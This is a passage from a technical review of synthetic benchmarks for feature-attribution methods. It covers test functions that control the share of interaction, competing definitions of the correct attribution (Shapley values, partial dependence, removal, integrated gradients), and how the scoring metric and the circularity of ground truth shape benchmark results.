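Selbæk and Hammer built a family of functions in which a single number, τ, sets the interaction's share. They start with an additive function A and a function H that contains only interactions:

A(x) = 1.2x₁ + 0.9 sin(1.5x₂) + 0.8(x₃² − 1) + tanh(2x₄) + Σⱼ₍ⱼ>₅₎ (0.6/√j) xⱼ

H(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 0.8x₅x₆

There are eight features, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. After rescaling A and H to have mean 0 and variance 1 in the sample, they combine them as

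f = κ(√(1 − τ)·A + √τ·H)

The constant κ gives f a standard deviation of 2.5 at every setting, so that changing τ does not also change the size of the signal. For classification, f is the log-odds of the positive class. For regression, the target is f plus normal noise with a standard deviation 0.3 times that of f.

The construction works because A and H are orthogonal when the features are independent. If x₁ is fixed, the average of x₁x₂ is x₁ times the average of x₂, which is zero. The average is also zero if x₂ or any other feature is fixed instead. The same holds for x₃x₄ and x₅x₆, so H averages zero whenever one feature is fixed and therefore has no main effects. Like the interaction terms in the previous section, H is orthogonal to every function of one feature, and so to A, which is a sum of such functions.

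The variance of f would normally include a term for the covariance of A and H, but that term now vanishes:

Var(f) = κ²[(1 − τ)·Var(A) + τ·Var(H)] = κ²

A contributes a fraction 1 − τ of this variance and H contributes τ. Because H has no main effects, the best additive approximation to f is κ√(1 − τ)·A, so the additive share is exactly 1 − τ. The square roots are necessary because variance depends on the square of a coefficient. If the weights were 1 − τ and τ, setting τ to 0.25 would give an interaction share of only 10%.

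Selbæk and Hammer used τ = 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. At τ = 0.75, they report an additive share of 0.255 instead of 0.25. A chance correlation between A and H in a sample of 2,000 cases could produce a difference of that size.

Another setting, ρ, is the correlation between every pair of features. It was set to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85, with τ held at 0.20. When ρ is above zero, the additive share is no longer 1 − τ, because the average of x₃x₄ for a fixed x₃ becomes ρx₃², a curved main effect that overlaps with the x₃² term already in A.

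Changing τ, the control for interaction, does not change the order of the interactions or the composition of A, though a tester might want to vary both. Every term in H is a pair. For independent features, about 60% of A's variance is linear and 40% is curvature. As τ rises from 0 to 0.75, the linear share of f's variance falls from 60% to 15% and the curvature share from 40% to 10%. A method that has trouble with both curvature and interaction would therefore face less curvature as interaction increased, and the effects of the two changes could partly offset each other.

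### Adding a control for non-linearity

A small example shows how to vary curvature and interaction separately. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal features, and let

f = √λ·x₁ + √γ·(x₁² − 1)/√2 + √τ·x₁x₂, with λ + γ + τ = 1

The three terms are a straight line, a parabola and an interaction. Each has mean 0 and variance 1. Subtracting 1 from x₁² removes its mean, and dividing by √2 reduces its variance from 2 to 1.

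The terms are also uncorrelated. The product of the linear and quadratic terms contains only odd powers of x₁, which average zero for a normal feature. The product of either term with x₁x₂ contains x₂ to the first power, which also averages zero. So λ, γ and τ are exactly the shares of the variance due to the linear effect, curvature and interaction. The best linear fit explains a share λ of the variance, and the additive terms together explain λ + γ.

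A tester can now compare functions that are equally non-linear for different reasons. With λ = 0.2, γ = 0.8 and τ = 0, the function is additive. With λ = 0.2, γ = 0 and τ = 0.8, it has no curvature, and one-feature curves can reproduce only 20% of its variance. In both cases, a linear fit leaves 80% of the variance unexplained.

At the input (2, 1), the additive version outputs 0.89 + 1.90 = 2.79, all of which comes from x₁. The interacting version outputs 0.89 + 1.79 = 2.68, where the 1.79 comes from x₁ and x₂ together. If an attribution method does worse on the interacting version, curvature cannot be the reason.

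These terms work only for standard normal features. For features uniform between −1 and 1, the corresponding terms are √3·x₁, (√5/2)(3x₁² − 1) and 3x₁x₂. With more features, the tester can add a linear and a quadratic term for each, and products of three or more features to raise the order of the interactions.

### Generating formulas at random

A family such as this one fixes the shares but always uses the same few shapes, so a method might succeed or fail because of a sine or a parabola in particular. Carmichael and Scheirer instead wrote a program, GENERATEMODEL, that assembles a new formula each time from a list of mathematical operations. They used it to create 2,000 functions with these settings:

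| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of features | 2, 4, 7, 16, 32, 64, 127, 256, 512, 1,024 |
| Dummy features, as a share of all features | 0, 23.75%, 47.5%, 71.25%, 95% |
| Non-linear operators per term | 0, 0.375, 0.75, 1.125, 1.5 |
| Interactions per feature used | 0, 0.167, 0.333, 0.5 |
| Features in each interaction | 2 or 3 |

The program builds a formula in five steps.

1. It chooses which features the function will use. The remaining ones are dummy features, which appear in the data but not in the formula.
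2. It spreads non-linear operators as evenly as possible over the chosen features and adds the resulting one-feature terms to the formula. If there are more operators than features, it nests them. Two operators per feature could give cos|x₁| + exp(√x₂).
3. It adds any feature that received no operator as a plain linear term.
4. It draws groups of two or three features for the interactions and builds non-linear terms from some of the groups. These can include operators such as a square or a logarithm, and the minimum or maximum of two features.
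5. It joins the features in the remaining groups by multiplication, with a probability of 80%, or by division, and adds these terms too.

Suppose a function has 16 features and no dummy features, with settings of 0.75 for non-linear operators and 0.5 for interactions. The program generates 12 non-linear and 4 linear one-feature terms, followed by 6 non-linear interactions and 2 products or ratios. The most extreme setting has 1,024 features, of which 95% are dummies, so only about 51 affect the output.

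The program labels division a linear operation, although x₄/x₁ is strongly curved in x₁. It also gives every chosen feature its own one-feature term, so it does not deliberately create inputs that act only through an interaction, as x₃ does in the Ishigami function.

### Undefined values and false interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer draw each feature independently from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. Several of the program's operators are undefined on part of that range, since negative numbers have no real square root or logarithm. The researchers check the domain of each formula and discard those that are never defined between −1 and 1. They still dropped 16 of the 2,000 functions because the inputs produced non-real values.

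A formula that is defined for every case in the data can still fail during an explanation, because LIME, SHAP and partial dependence all evaluate the model at altered inputs. For example, if a method changes x₁ to −0.2, a formula containing √x₁ has no real output. Because of such failures, and limits on time and memory for some methods, LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the functions, compared with 82% for partial dependence and 91% for SHAP. The methods' average scores on the generated functions therefore cover different sets of functions. The missing functions are probably not a random selection, since failures were typical of formulas with narrow domains.

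Division can leave a function without a defined additive share. When x₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, for example, the ratio x₄/x₁ has infinite variance because values of x₁ close to zero produce very large outputs. This problem is less visible because a sample will always give a figure for the share, but that figure depends mostly on the few cases where x₁ is closest to zero.

Some terms also look like interactions but are not. One of the example formulas in Carmichael and Scheirer is

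F = x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

Wherever log(x₁x₄) is defined, it is additive, like log(x₁x₂) in the previous section. The only connection between x₁ and x₄ in this term is that they must have the same sign, which happens half the time when they are drawn independently between −1 and 1. The ratio x₄/x₁ is a real interaction. Counting the terms that contain two features would therefore give two interactions in this formula, when there is only one.

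*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) includes the test function x₁² − 0.5x₂² + sin(2πx₁) and describes the sine as a non-linear interaction. The sine depends only on x₁, so the whole function is additive, and success on it is not evidence that a method can handle interactions. One could also make the opposite mistake and treat exp(x₁ + x₂) as additive because it contains only a sum. It equals exp(x₁) times exp(x₂), so the features interact.

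A tester can use four evaluations to check whether two features interact in a term f. If they don't, f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′) is zero for every choice of values, with the other features held fixed. For log(x₁x₄) at the values 1 and 2, this is 0 − log 2 − log 2 + log 4 = 0. For x₄/x₁ it is 1 − ½ − 2 + 1 = −½, so x₁ and x₄ interact.

### Metafunctions

Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs affect the variation in its output, has its own random generators of test functions, called metafunctions. William Becker proposed one in 2020 after observing that comparisons of estimators depended heavily on the test function. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020), Puy, Becker and colleagues extended it to compare eight ways of estimating the total index. They argue that standard test functions such as the Ishigami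 and g-functions cover only a narrow range of behaviour, while the form of a real model is usually unknown.

The metafunction has between 3 and 100 inputs. It assigns each input one of ten curves at random, including a line, a parabola, a step, a wave and a flat line, which makes the input a dummy feature. For 30% to 50% of all pairs of inputs and 10% to 30% of all triples, it multiplies the inputs' curves together. It then adds these products to the single curves, giving every term a random coefficient. Most coefficients come from a narrow normal distribution and 30% come from a wide one, so a few terms usually dominate. The distribution of the inputs is also random.

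All inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the curves are defined throughout that range. The reciprocal curve, for example, uses 1/(x + 0.1) instead of 1/x, so it never divides by zero. This avoids the undefined values and infinite variances that can arise with GENERATEMODEL.

The number of interactions grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 10 inputs there are 120 possible triples, of which the metafunction uses 12 to 36. With 100 inputs there are 161,700 possible triples, and the metafunction uses at least 16,170 of them, while it uses at most 100 single curves.

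Other researchers have reused the idea. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) draws 1,000 functions from nine basic curves, and *sensobol* (2021), a package for the statistical language R, includes a ready-made metafunction.

Puy and colleagues state that they could not calculate the true indices analytically because the functions take so many forms, so they estimated them from large random samples. They suggest that orthogonal curves would make exact values possible, and leave this to future work. Exact values seem possible even without orthogonal curves, because the inputs are independent and every term is a product of one-input curves. A tester can write each curve as its mean plus a deviation and multiply out, as in the previous section, then calculate the exact share of every main effect and interaction from the curves' means and variances.

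### Counts of terms and shares of variance

Both random generators control how many interactions a formula contains. The number of terms is a poor guide to their share of the variance, as an example from *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) illustrates:

f = 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

Three of the function's five terms are products, and two of those involve three features. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with a mean of ½, so much of the variation in each product is a main effect. Main effects account for 88% of the variance, pairwise interactions for 11% and three-way interactions for 1%. With inputs uniform between −1 and 1, interactions account for 42% of the variance of the same formula.

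Raising the interaction order in GENERATEMODEL makes a function more complex but can reduce the share of its variance that comes from interactions. For example, a function might have 16 linear terms with coefficients of 1 and features uniform between −1 and 1, the range Carmichael and Scheirer use. Each linear term has a variance of 1/3, while a product of two features has a variance of 1/9 and a product of three has 1/27. Adding eight products of two features gives an interaction share of 14%, but adding eight products of three gives only 5%. A method that ignores interactions would therefore make a smaller error, relative to the function's total variance, on the function with the higher order.

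The metafunction has a similar limitation. The shares depend not only on the number of active products but also on the random coefficients and the means of the curves. Puy and colleagues found that the fractions of active pairs and triples did not affect any estimator's accuracy. The estimators may be insensitive to interaction, or the fractions may have changed the interaction's share too little to matter, since they varied only within narrow ranges.

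Random generators can still be used to measure how much an estimator's accuracy depends on the form of the function, which a single family cannot. In the same study, the function's form, including the distribution of its inputs, accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well three of the most accurate estimators ranked the inputs.

A tester can get both variety and control by generating a random formula and then adjusting it. Suppose the inputs are independent and the function f has finite variance and contains both main effects and interactions. The tester calculates the best additive approximation f_add from the partial dependence curves and subtracts it from f to get the remainder r. These two parts are orthogonal, so they can replace A and H. Once the tester has centred both parts and rescaled them to unit variance, the function √(1 − τ)·f_add + √τ·r has an additive share of exactly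 1 − τ, and its shapes still come from the random generator.

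## What the correct attribution is when features interact

A formula determines how much of a function's variance comes from interaction, but not which feature should get the credit. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* calls the attribution for a linear model canonical and adds that non-linear functions need a new definition. The difficulty is that interaction terms belong to several features at once and can be divided among them in more than one reasonable way.

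### Three definitions, three rankings

Consider

f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ + 5x₃

where the features are independent and have mean zero. The average output is then also zero. At the input (1, 3, 1) the output is 1 + 3 + 6 + 5 = 15, and the 6 comes from the interaction.

Partial dependence fixes one feature and averages over the others. With x₁ fixed at 1, the interaction averages to zero because x₂ averages to zero, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1. In the same way, x₂ gets 3 and x₃ gets 5.

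The opposite approach removes one feature at a time by averaging over it and keeping the others. Without x₁, the output falls from 15 to 8, so x₁ gets an attribution of 7. Without x₂, it falls to 6, so x₂ gets 9. Without x₃, it falls to 10, so x₃ gets 5.

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added. Adding x₁ raises the output by 1 if x₂ is absent and by 7 if x₂ is present. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of x₁ is 4. Adding x₂ raises the output by 3 or 9, depending on whether x₁ is present, so its value is 6. Adding x₃ always raises the output by 5, so its value is 5.

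| Definition | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | x₃, x₂, x₁ |
| Shapley value | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 | x₂, x₃, x₁ |
| Removing one at a time | 7 | 9 | 5 | 21 | x₂, x₁, x₃ |

The definitions differ only in whether they give each of the two interacting features none, half or all of the interaction. If x₁ and x₂ each receive a fraction w of the interaction's value of 6, their attributions are 1 + 6w and 3 + 6w. The attribution of x₂ exceeds that of x₃ when w > 1/3, and the attribution of x₁ exceeds that of x₃ when w > 2/3.

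Each definition suits a different question. Partial dependence describes how the output differs on average among cases with a given feature value. Removal measures how much this one output depends on a feature, given all the others. The Shapley value divides the full 15 among the features.

Requiring the attributions to add up to 15 rules out the other two definitions, but it still allows uneven splits such as 7, 3 and 5. The even split comes from a symmetry requirement. Sarpong and Commey set out the argument for a payoff that exists only when every member of some group is present. Non-members get nothing, members are interchangeable, and the shares must add up to the payoff, so each member gets an equal share. Any assignment of payoffs to combinations of features is a weighted sum of these cases, so a linearity requirement extends the rule to every such assignment.

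The correct attribution also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1) as an example. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives ½ to each feature. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ changes between the baseline and the input. Each attribution is correct for its baseline, and Sarpong and Commey think that asking which one is correct is usually ill-posed.

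Interaction also makes a feature's Shapley value depend on the other features. In the example, the value for x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂, which is 4 when x₂ is 3 but −2 when x₂ is −3. Conversely, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that if every SHAP value in some region stays the same to within an error ε when the other features change, an additive function approximates the model there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. The three definitions should then nearly agree, provided that the values standing in for absent features come from the same region. However, the bound is loose, since with ten features it is 100ε.

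### Curvature inside an interaction

In the example so far, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same attributions as the Shapley value: 4, 6 and 5. The two methods can differ when the interaction is curved. Suppose we add the term x₁²x₂, which equals 3 at the input (1, 3, 1), and use a baseline of zero for both methods.

For the Shapley value, the new term is zero whenever either feature is zero. Whichever feature comes second adds the whole 3, so each gets 1.5. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline, on which the features are αx₁ and αx₂ as α rises from 0 to 1:

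x₁: x₁ ∫ 2(αx₁)(αx₂) dα = 2x₁²x₂ ∫ α² dα = ⅔ x₁²x₂

x₂: x₂ ∫ (αx₁)² dα = x₁²x₂ ∫ α² dα = ⅓ x₁²x₂

Integrated gradients therefore gives 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. For the whole function, the Shapley values are 5.5, 7.5 and 5, and integrated gradients gives 6, 7 and 5. More generally, integrated gradients divides x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ in proportion to the powers a and b, while the Shapley value always divides it equally.

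The Shapley value and integrated gradients satisfy different symmetry requirements. The Shapley value depends only on the four outputs with each feature present or absent, and x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable in those outputs. The requirement for integrated gradients applies only when swapping the two features leaves the formula unchanged, and swapping them turns x₁²x₂ into x₂²x₁. Symmetry therefore cannot establish whether the attribution should be split equally or two-thirds to one-third.

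Replacing the zero baseline with background data gives a third attribution. If x₁ has a variance of 1, x₁² averages 1, so fixing x₂ alone raises the average output by 3. Fixing x₁ at 1 as well then changes nothing, and the Shapley value of the term is 0 for x₁ and 3 for x₂.

The new term also makes gradient times input and removal give different results. On the original function, both gave 7, 9 and 5, because the function is linear in each feature when the others are fixed. With x₁²x₂ added, setting one feature at a time to zero gives 10, 12 and 5, but gradient times input gives 13, 12 and 5, which ranks x₁ first instead of x₂.

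### What benchmark designers take as correct

Anyone who builds a benchmark has to pick one of these quantities, or a similar one. The simplest choice is the coefficients of a linear model, but neither SHAP nor LIME outputs coefficients in the original units. Suppose a linear model has a coefficient of 5 for a feature with a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and a value of 13 in the case being explained. The feature's contribution is 5 × 13 = 65. SHAP measures from the mean, so it returns 5 × (13 − 10) = 15. LIME standardises the features before fitting its line, so it returns 5 × 2 = 10.

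The four numbers describe the same straight line, and comparing them directly would count their differences as errors. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore first convert everything to contributions. They divide LIME's coefficient by the standard deviation and multiply by the feature's value, which gives 65. They add the average contribution, 50, to SHAP's 15, which also gives 65.

A second option is the exact Shapley value of the formula. When the features are independent, a designer can calculate it from the Hoeffding terms by giving each feature its main effect, half of every pair term that includes it, a third of every three-way term that includes it, and so on. This is easy for a formula with few terms, and the exact value suits a test of how accurately SHAP software estimates Shapley values.

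*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses gradients instead. The benchmark has three classification tasks with 20 features each, of which only five or six matter. In the interaction task, the scores of the three classes are x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄, and the label is the class with the highest score after noise is added. For the two non-linear tasks, Katakam estimates the slope of the true score by moving each feature slightly up and down, multiplies the slope by the feature's value, and scales the absolute values of these products to sum to one.

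Defining the correct attribution as the slope of the first class's score creates a problem unrelated to curvature. Under this definition, x₃, x₄ and x₅ get zero attribution. But a case belongs to the first class only if that class's score is higher than the others, and the second class's score depends on exactly those three features. A network trained on the labels learns only differences between scores, so a method that gives x₃ some credit may be describing the network correctly.

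Lee and colleagues derive the correct attributions by setting inputs to a baseline value, which is zero in most cases. In their interaction test, a binary feature determines the weight of a second, continuous feature. Three gradient-based methods matched the benchmark's answer exactly on the hand-built network, while a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling had a mean squared error of 0.073. Shapley values assign the binary feature part of the credit for the change in weight, so some of that error probably comes from defining the correct attribution differently.

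### Interventions on birds, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built a framework for three kinds of data from the idea of changing the input and observing the model. They started from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images that Robin Hesse and colleagues published in 2023. Each bird has six parts (beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body), and a particular combination of parts defines each of the 50 classes. The importance of a part is the model's output for the full bird minus its output with that part missing. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the model was trained on.

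For the first kind of data, the researchers reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes. This left 47 classes, because some had differed only in colour. For the second, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded the distance from each point to a fixed centre, which gave a series of up to 1,251 values. Removing a wing from the image changes a stretch of that series.

The third kind is a table with three features, each restricted to steps of 0.01 between 0 and 1. The label is positive if

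0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The sum on the left is additive, and the threshold creates the interaction. Parts of a tabular input cannot be removed, so the intervention is to lower one feature by a single step and record the change in the model's output. This avoids choosing a baseline and keeps the altered inputs within the range of the training data.

The researchers then scored nine methods. Besides those already introduced, they used DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through a network; RISE, which averages the model's outputs over random masks; two variants of T-SHAP, a version of SHAP for time series; and LORE, which learns rules from cases similar to the one it explains. KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that works with any model, and the plain gradient is the slope, not multiplied by the input. The main score, which is at most 1,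 is the overlap between the correct and the estimated importances. AUC measures how well a method separates important pixels from others, and 0.5 is chance level.

| Method | Silhouettes, overlap | Silhouettes, AUC | Outlines, overlap | Table, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | | 0.636 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | | 0.642 |
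| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| T-SHAP, window variant | | | 0.424 | |
| T-SHAP, ROI variant | | | 0.386 | |
| LORE | | | | 0.784 |

The gradient scores almost perfectly in the table because the benchmark defines the correct attribution as the change in output over a step of 0.01. That change is roughly 0.01 times the slope, so the score comes from comparing the gradient with a scaled approximation of itself.

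The same definition penalises methods that measure contributions from zero, even when they compute those contributions exactly. Take 3x₁ + 2x₂ at the input (0.2, 0.8). Lowering each feature by one step changes the output by 0.03 and 0.02, so the definition sets the correct shares at 60% and 40%. Integrated gradients returns contributions of 0.6 and 1.6, or 27% and 73%. The overlap is only 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.67, although nobody disputes the contributions of a linear function. The definition again confuses coefficients with contributions. Estimation error also probably doesn't explain KernelSHAP's low score on the table, since three features have only eight combinations of present and absent.

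On the outlines, KernelSHAP treated each point as a separate feature, while the benchmark removes whole body parts. RISE did best, and it masks stretches of the series, which is closer to removing whole body parts. The researchers also suggest that KernelSHAP did worse because they used a small background sample to save computing time.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that different families of methods suit different kinds of data. The results fit that conclusion, but the definition of importance changed along with the data, from the effect of removing a whole part to the effect of lowering a number by 0.01. Repeating the table experiment with features set to zero would help show whether the data or the definition explains the results.

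Removing parts one at a time can miss parts that matter. If a bird's beak and tail would each be enough to identify its class, removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so both get zero attribution, even though removing both might change the prediction completely. Removal would leave out their shared contribution here, whereas it counted the interaction twice in the example at the start of this section.

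### Comparing groups instead of single features

Carmichael and Scheirer's algorithm, MATCHEFFECTS, puts features that interact into one group and compares only the group's total, so it doesn't have to divide the interaction among them.

1. It lists the terms of the formula by the features they contain. For f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ + 5x₃ these are {1}, {2}, {1, 2} and {3}.
2. It lists the explanation's terms in the same way, here {1}, {2} and {3}.
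3. It links a term of the formula to a term of the explanation if they share a feature. The term {1, 2} is linked to both {1} and {2}.
4. It collects all terms that are connected through links, directly or indirectly. Here {1}, {2} and {1, 2} form one group with the explanation's {1} and {2}, and {3} forms another.
5. If the two sides of a group contain identical terms, it compares them one by one. Otherwise it compares their sums.

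The correct totals at (1, 3, 1) are 10 for the first group and 5 for the second. The Shapley values in the first group sum to 4 + 6 = 10, so they pass. Partial dependence gives 4 and removal gives 16, so both fail. An explanation that assigned −90 to x₁ and 100 to x₂ would also pass, because the algorithm cannot detect a bad split within a group.

If all features interact with each other, there is only one group, and any explanation that adds up to the model's output gets a perfect score. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report a second number, MaIoU, to show how informative the matching was. For each link, they divide the number of features the two linked terms share by the number that appear in either. They average these ratios within each group and then across groups. In the example, the links in the first group have ratios of 1, 1, ½ and ½, which average 0.75. The second group has a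 ratio of 1, so MaIoU is 0.875.

In tests on real datasets, SHAP's MaIoU was 0.98 on Boston house prices and 0.97 on COMPAS, but 0.66 on credit applications and 0.5 on images of digits. The image network combined pixels in pairs, so every link had a ratio of ½.

MaIoU is a clear warning sign when one term contains every feature, since each link then has a ratio of 1/d. It is less informative about chains. Suppose a formula has 100 one-feature terms and the products x₁x₂, x₂x₃ and so on up to x₉₉x₁₀₀. All 100 features end up in one group, so the test compares only a single pair of numbers, but MaIoU is still 0.67 because the one-feature terms match perfectly.

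Large groups probably occurred in Carmichael and Scheirer's synthetic tests as well. Their highest setting has one interaction for every two features in use. If each interaction joins three features drawn uniformly at random and there are many features, about three quarters of the features fall into one group, by a standard random-graph calculation. The number of interactions then affects how strict the test is as well as how difficult the function is.

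### Why exact Shapley values cannot fail this test

Suppose a formula is a sum of parts F₁, F₂ and so on, where each part uses only the features of one group. When SHAP averages the outputs over background data, the parts stay separate, so a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual parts. For every part outside its own group, the feature is a dummy and gets zero. Within its group, the values add up to the whole change in that part:

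Σ φᵢ over group g = F_g(x) − E[F_g]

Carmichael and Scheirer add the average E[F_g] back before comparing, which gives F_g(x), the correct total. The match is exact for interactions of any strength or order, as long as both averages come from the same background data.

SHAP was the most accurate of the five methods in their tests, but its errors grew as interactions became more numerous and involved more features. By the derivation above, the quantity SHAP estimates matches the benchmark exactly, so those errors must come from estimation. KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of the 2ᵈ combinations of present and absent features and fits a linear regression to the results. If the function is additive, the results lie exactly on a linear function, and any sample with enough variety recovers it. Interactions make the results depart from a linear function, and a limited sample does not average out these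 departures completely, so the errors would grow with interaction.

One of their illustrations is hard to explain even in this way. For x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, SHAP's total moves further from the correct one as one of the features approaches zero, with an average distance of 2.54. Both active features belong to the same group, and the function has so few features that SHAP can evaluate every combination. The cause may be numerical, since the formula can be undefined or enormous at the altered inputs that SHAP creates.

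Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for correlated features, did much worse than SHAP. Their synthetic features were independent, which makes the exact values of the two versions identical, so the gap on those data must also come from how the values are estimated.

Exact integrated gradients would also pass the test, after a similar correction for the baseline, because its attributions add up within each part. Partial dependence cannot pass in general, even when computed exactly, because it leaves out part of the interaction.

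### Circularity

These results support a general objection to ground truth for feature attributions. Every correct attribution depends on some attribution rule, so a benchmark may give the best score to the method closest to its designer's rule.

The clearest case is *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, by Amiri, Weber and colleagues. They generated data from known equations, including a small set of 54 loan decisions, and tested LIME on neural networks trained on these data. They obtained the correct explanation of each case by fitting a line to the most similar cases in the generated data, using LIME's own regression settings. They recommend generally running the last steps of the method under test on the true data. Such a test can show whether LIME's altered inputs and the network's outputs resemble the true data, but not whether a straight line describes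 the function well, because the correct answer is also a straight line.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise this design for assuming that LIME is correct, although their own table experiment favours the gradient in much the same way. Katakam also calls it circular to judge methods by their agreement with each other, but then scores a new method, AGOP-IxG, against gradient times input. AGOP-IxG is gradient times input with a filter that suppresses directions in which the model's slope varies little across the training data. It had the best rank correlation on all three tasks.

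Plain gradient times input shares the benchmark's definition of attribution, yet its rank correlation on the interaction task was 0.431, behind SHAP at 0.466 and AGOP-IxG at 0.534, and it came last on the linear task. The benchmark takes its slopes from the true function, while the methods use a trained network, whose slopes are noisier. The filter may therefore have improved estimates of the benchmark's quantity, but the result does not establish that this is the right quantity to estimate.

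The usual reply to this objection is that researchers should state a benchmark's definition of correct attribution before scoring any method. Sarpong and Commey likewise ask researchers to report the choices behind their figures, such as the reference point and what it means for a feature to be absent. Once those choices are fixed, a low score means either that the method estimated the benchmark's quantity badly or that it was designed to estimate a different one. In the second case, the score measures the difference between two definitions, which researchers could often calculate without running an experiment.

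I think the reply is right as far as it goes, but stating a definition does not justify it.

The choice of attribution should depend on how it will be used. An applicant who asks whether a different income would have changed the decision needs to know the effect of changing income alone. An auditor who has to divide a score among its causes needs attributions that sum to that score.

Selbæk and Hammer score explanations without naming a correct attribution. They add up each feature's effect to rebuild the model's predictions, then measure how close the rebuilt predictions come to the originals. But this standard also favours one definition, partial dependence, which by their theorem is the best possible explanation when features are independent. In the opening example, partial dependence does not assign the interaction to any feature.

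Some checks depend less on which definition of attribution is chosen. All the definitions in the opening example give zero to a dummy feature, meaning one that the function ignores, and so do integrated gradients and gradient times input. Giving credit to a dummy feature is therefore an error under any of them, at least when the method explains the formula itself.

### How the choice of score changes the result

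Even with a fixed definition of the correct attribution, which explanation scores best can depend on how the benchmark measures distance from it. Suppose the Shapley values 4, 6 and 5 are correct, and two explanations give the values in the other rows of the first table.

| Score | Partial dependence (1, 3, 5) | Removal (7, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 4.24 | 4.24 |
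| Cosine distance (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top feature correct | no | yes |
| Top two features correct | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Euclidean distance measures the size of the errors, which is the same for both. Cosine distance compares only the proportions between attributions, so an explanation that doubled every correct attribution would have a cosine distance of zero. In Carmichael and Scheirer's synthetic tests, whether LIME or MAPLE, another method that fits local linear models, scored better depended on the distance used.

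Amiri and colleagues found a similar conflict between distance and order. LIME's coefficients were closer to the correct ones on their travel-time data (average closeness 0.76) than on the loan data (0.47), but LIME ranked all the features correctly far less often on the travel-time data. The comparison of closeness is less certain because they scaled it to the range of each dataset.

The highest rank correlation a method can realistically reach is lower when many features are irrelevant. In Katakam's linear task, 15 of the 20 features have a correct attribution of zero, so they tie for last place. A method that ranks the five relevant features perfectly but gives the others tiny, unequal attributions reaches a rank correlation of only 0.76. AGOP-IxG's 0.707 and LIME's 0.696 are therefore much closer to the best realistic result than they appear.

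Top-k precision, the share of the k most important features that a method finds, has a related problem in the interaction task, where Katakam sets k to 6. If the correct attribution comes from the score of one class, only three or four features have a non-zero value, and the remaining places go to features tied at zero, chosen arbitrarily. On the linear task, LIME had the best top-k precision, at 0.915 against 0.895 for AGOP-IxG, but it gave 17% of its attribution to irrelevant features, compared with 7% for AGOP-IxG.

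Katakam's scores also use absolute values, so they don't penalize a method for reporting that a feature lowered the output when the feature actually raised it. That error would be serious for a rejected loan applicant.

On the bird silhouettes, LIME had the lowest overlap of the six methods and the highest AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME first divides the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background. This separation raises AUC, so an explanation that shaded the whole bird evenly could score well without showing whether the beak or the tail determined the class.

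## Explaining the formula, a trained model or a hand-built network

A tester who has a formula and a definition of the correct attribution still has to choose what the method will explain: the formula itself, a model trained on data from the formula, or a network with hand-set weights. This choice affects which methods can run and what a low score could mean.

### Explaining the formula itself

LIME, SHAP and partial dependence need only a model's outputs, so a tester can use a few lines of code that evaluate x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ as the model. The tester knows this model exactly, so a wrong attribution can come only from poor estimation, a fault in the software, or a different definition of attribution.

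Gradient times input and integrated gradients also need derivatives. Software can differentiate most formulas, but a rule that outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 below it has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its gradients are uninformative. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation work through a network's layers, so they cannot run on a formula.

A formula also follows the same rule everywhere it is defined, whereas a trained model can behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data. LIME and SHAP create such inputs when they alter features, so testing them on a formula leaves out this difficulty.

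Guidotti, who also worked on the bird silhouettes, had published generators of synthetic classifiers with ground-truth explanations in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (2021). Lee and colleagues describe their benchmark, XAI-Units, as related to his work, but they focus on testing one kind of model behaviour at a time.

### Training a model on the formula's data

In practice people mostly explain trained models, so many benchmarks use a model trained on data from a known function. These benchmarks have to account for the difference between the true function and the fitted model, which the early ones did in different ways.

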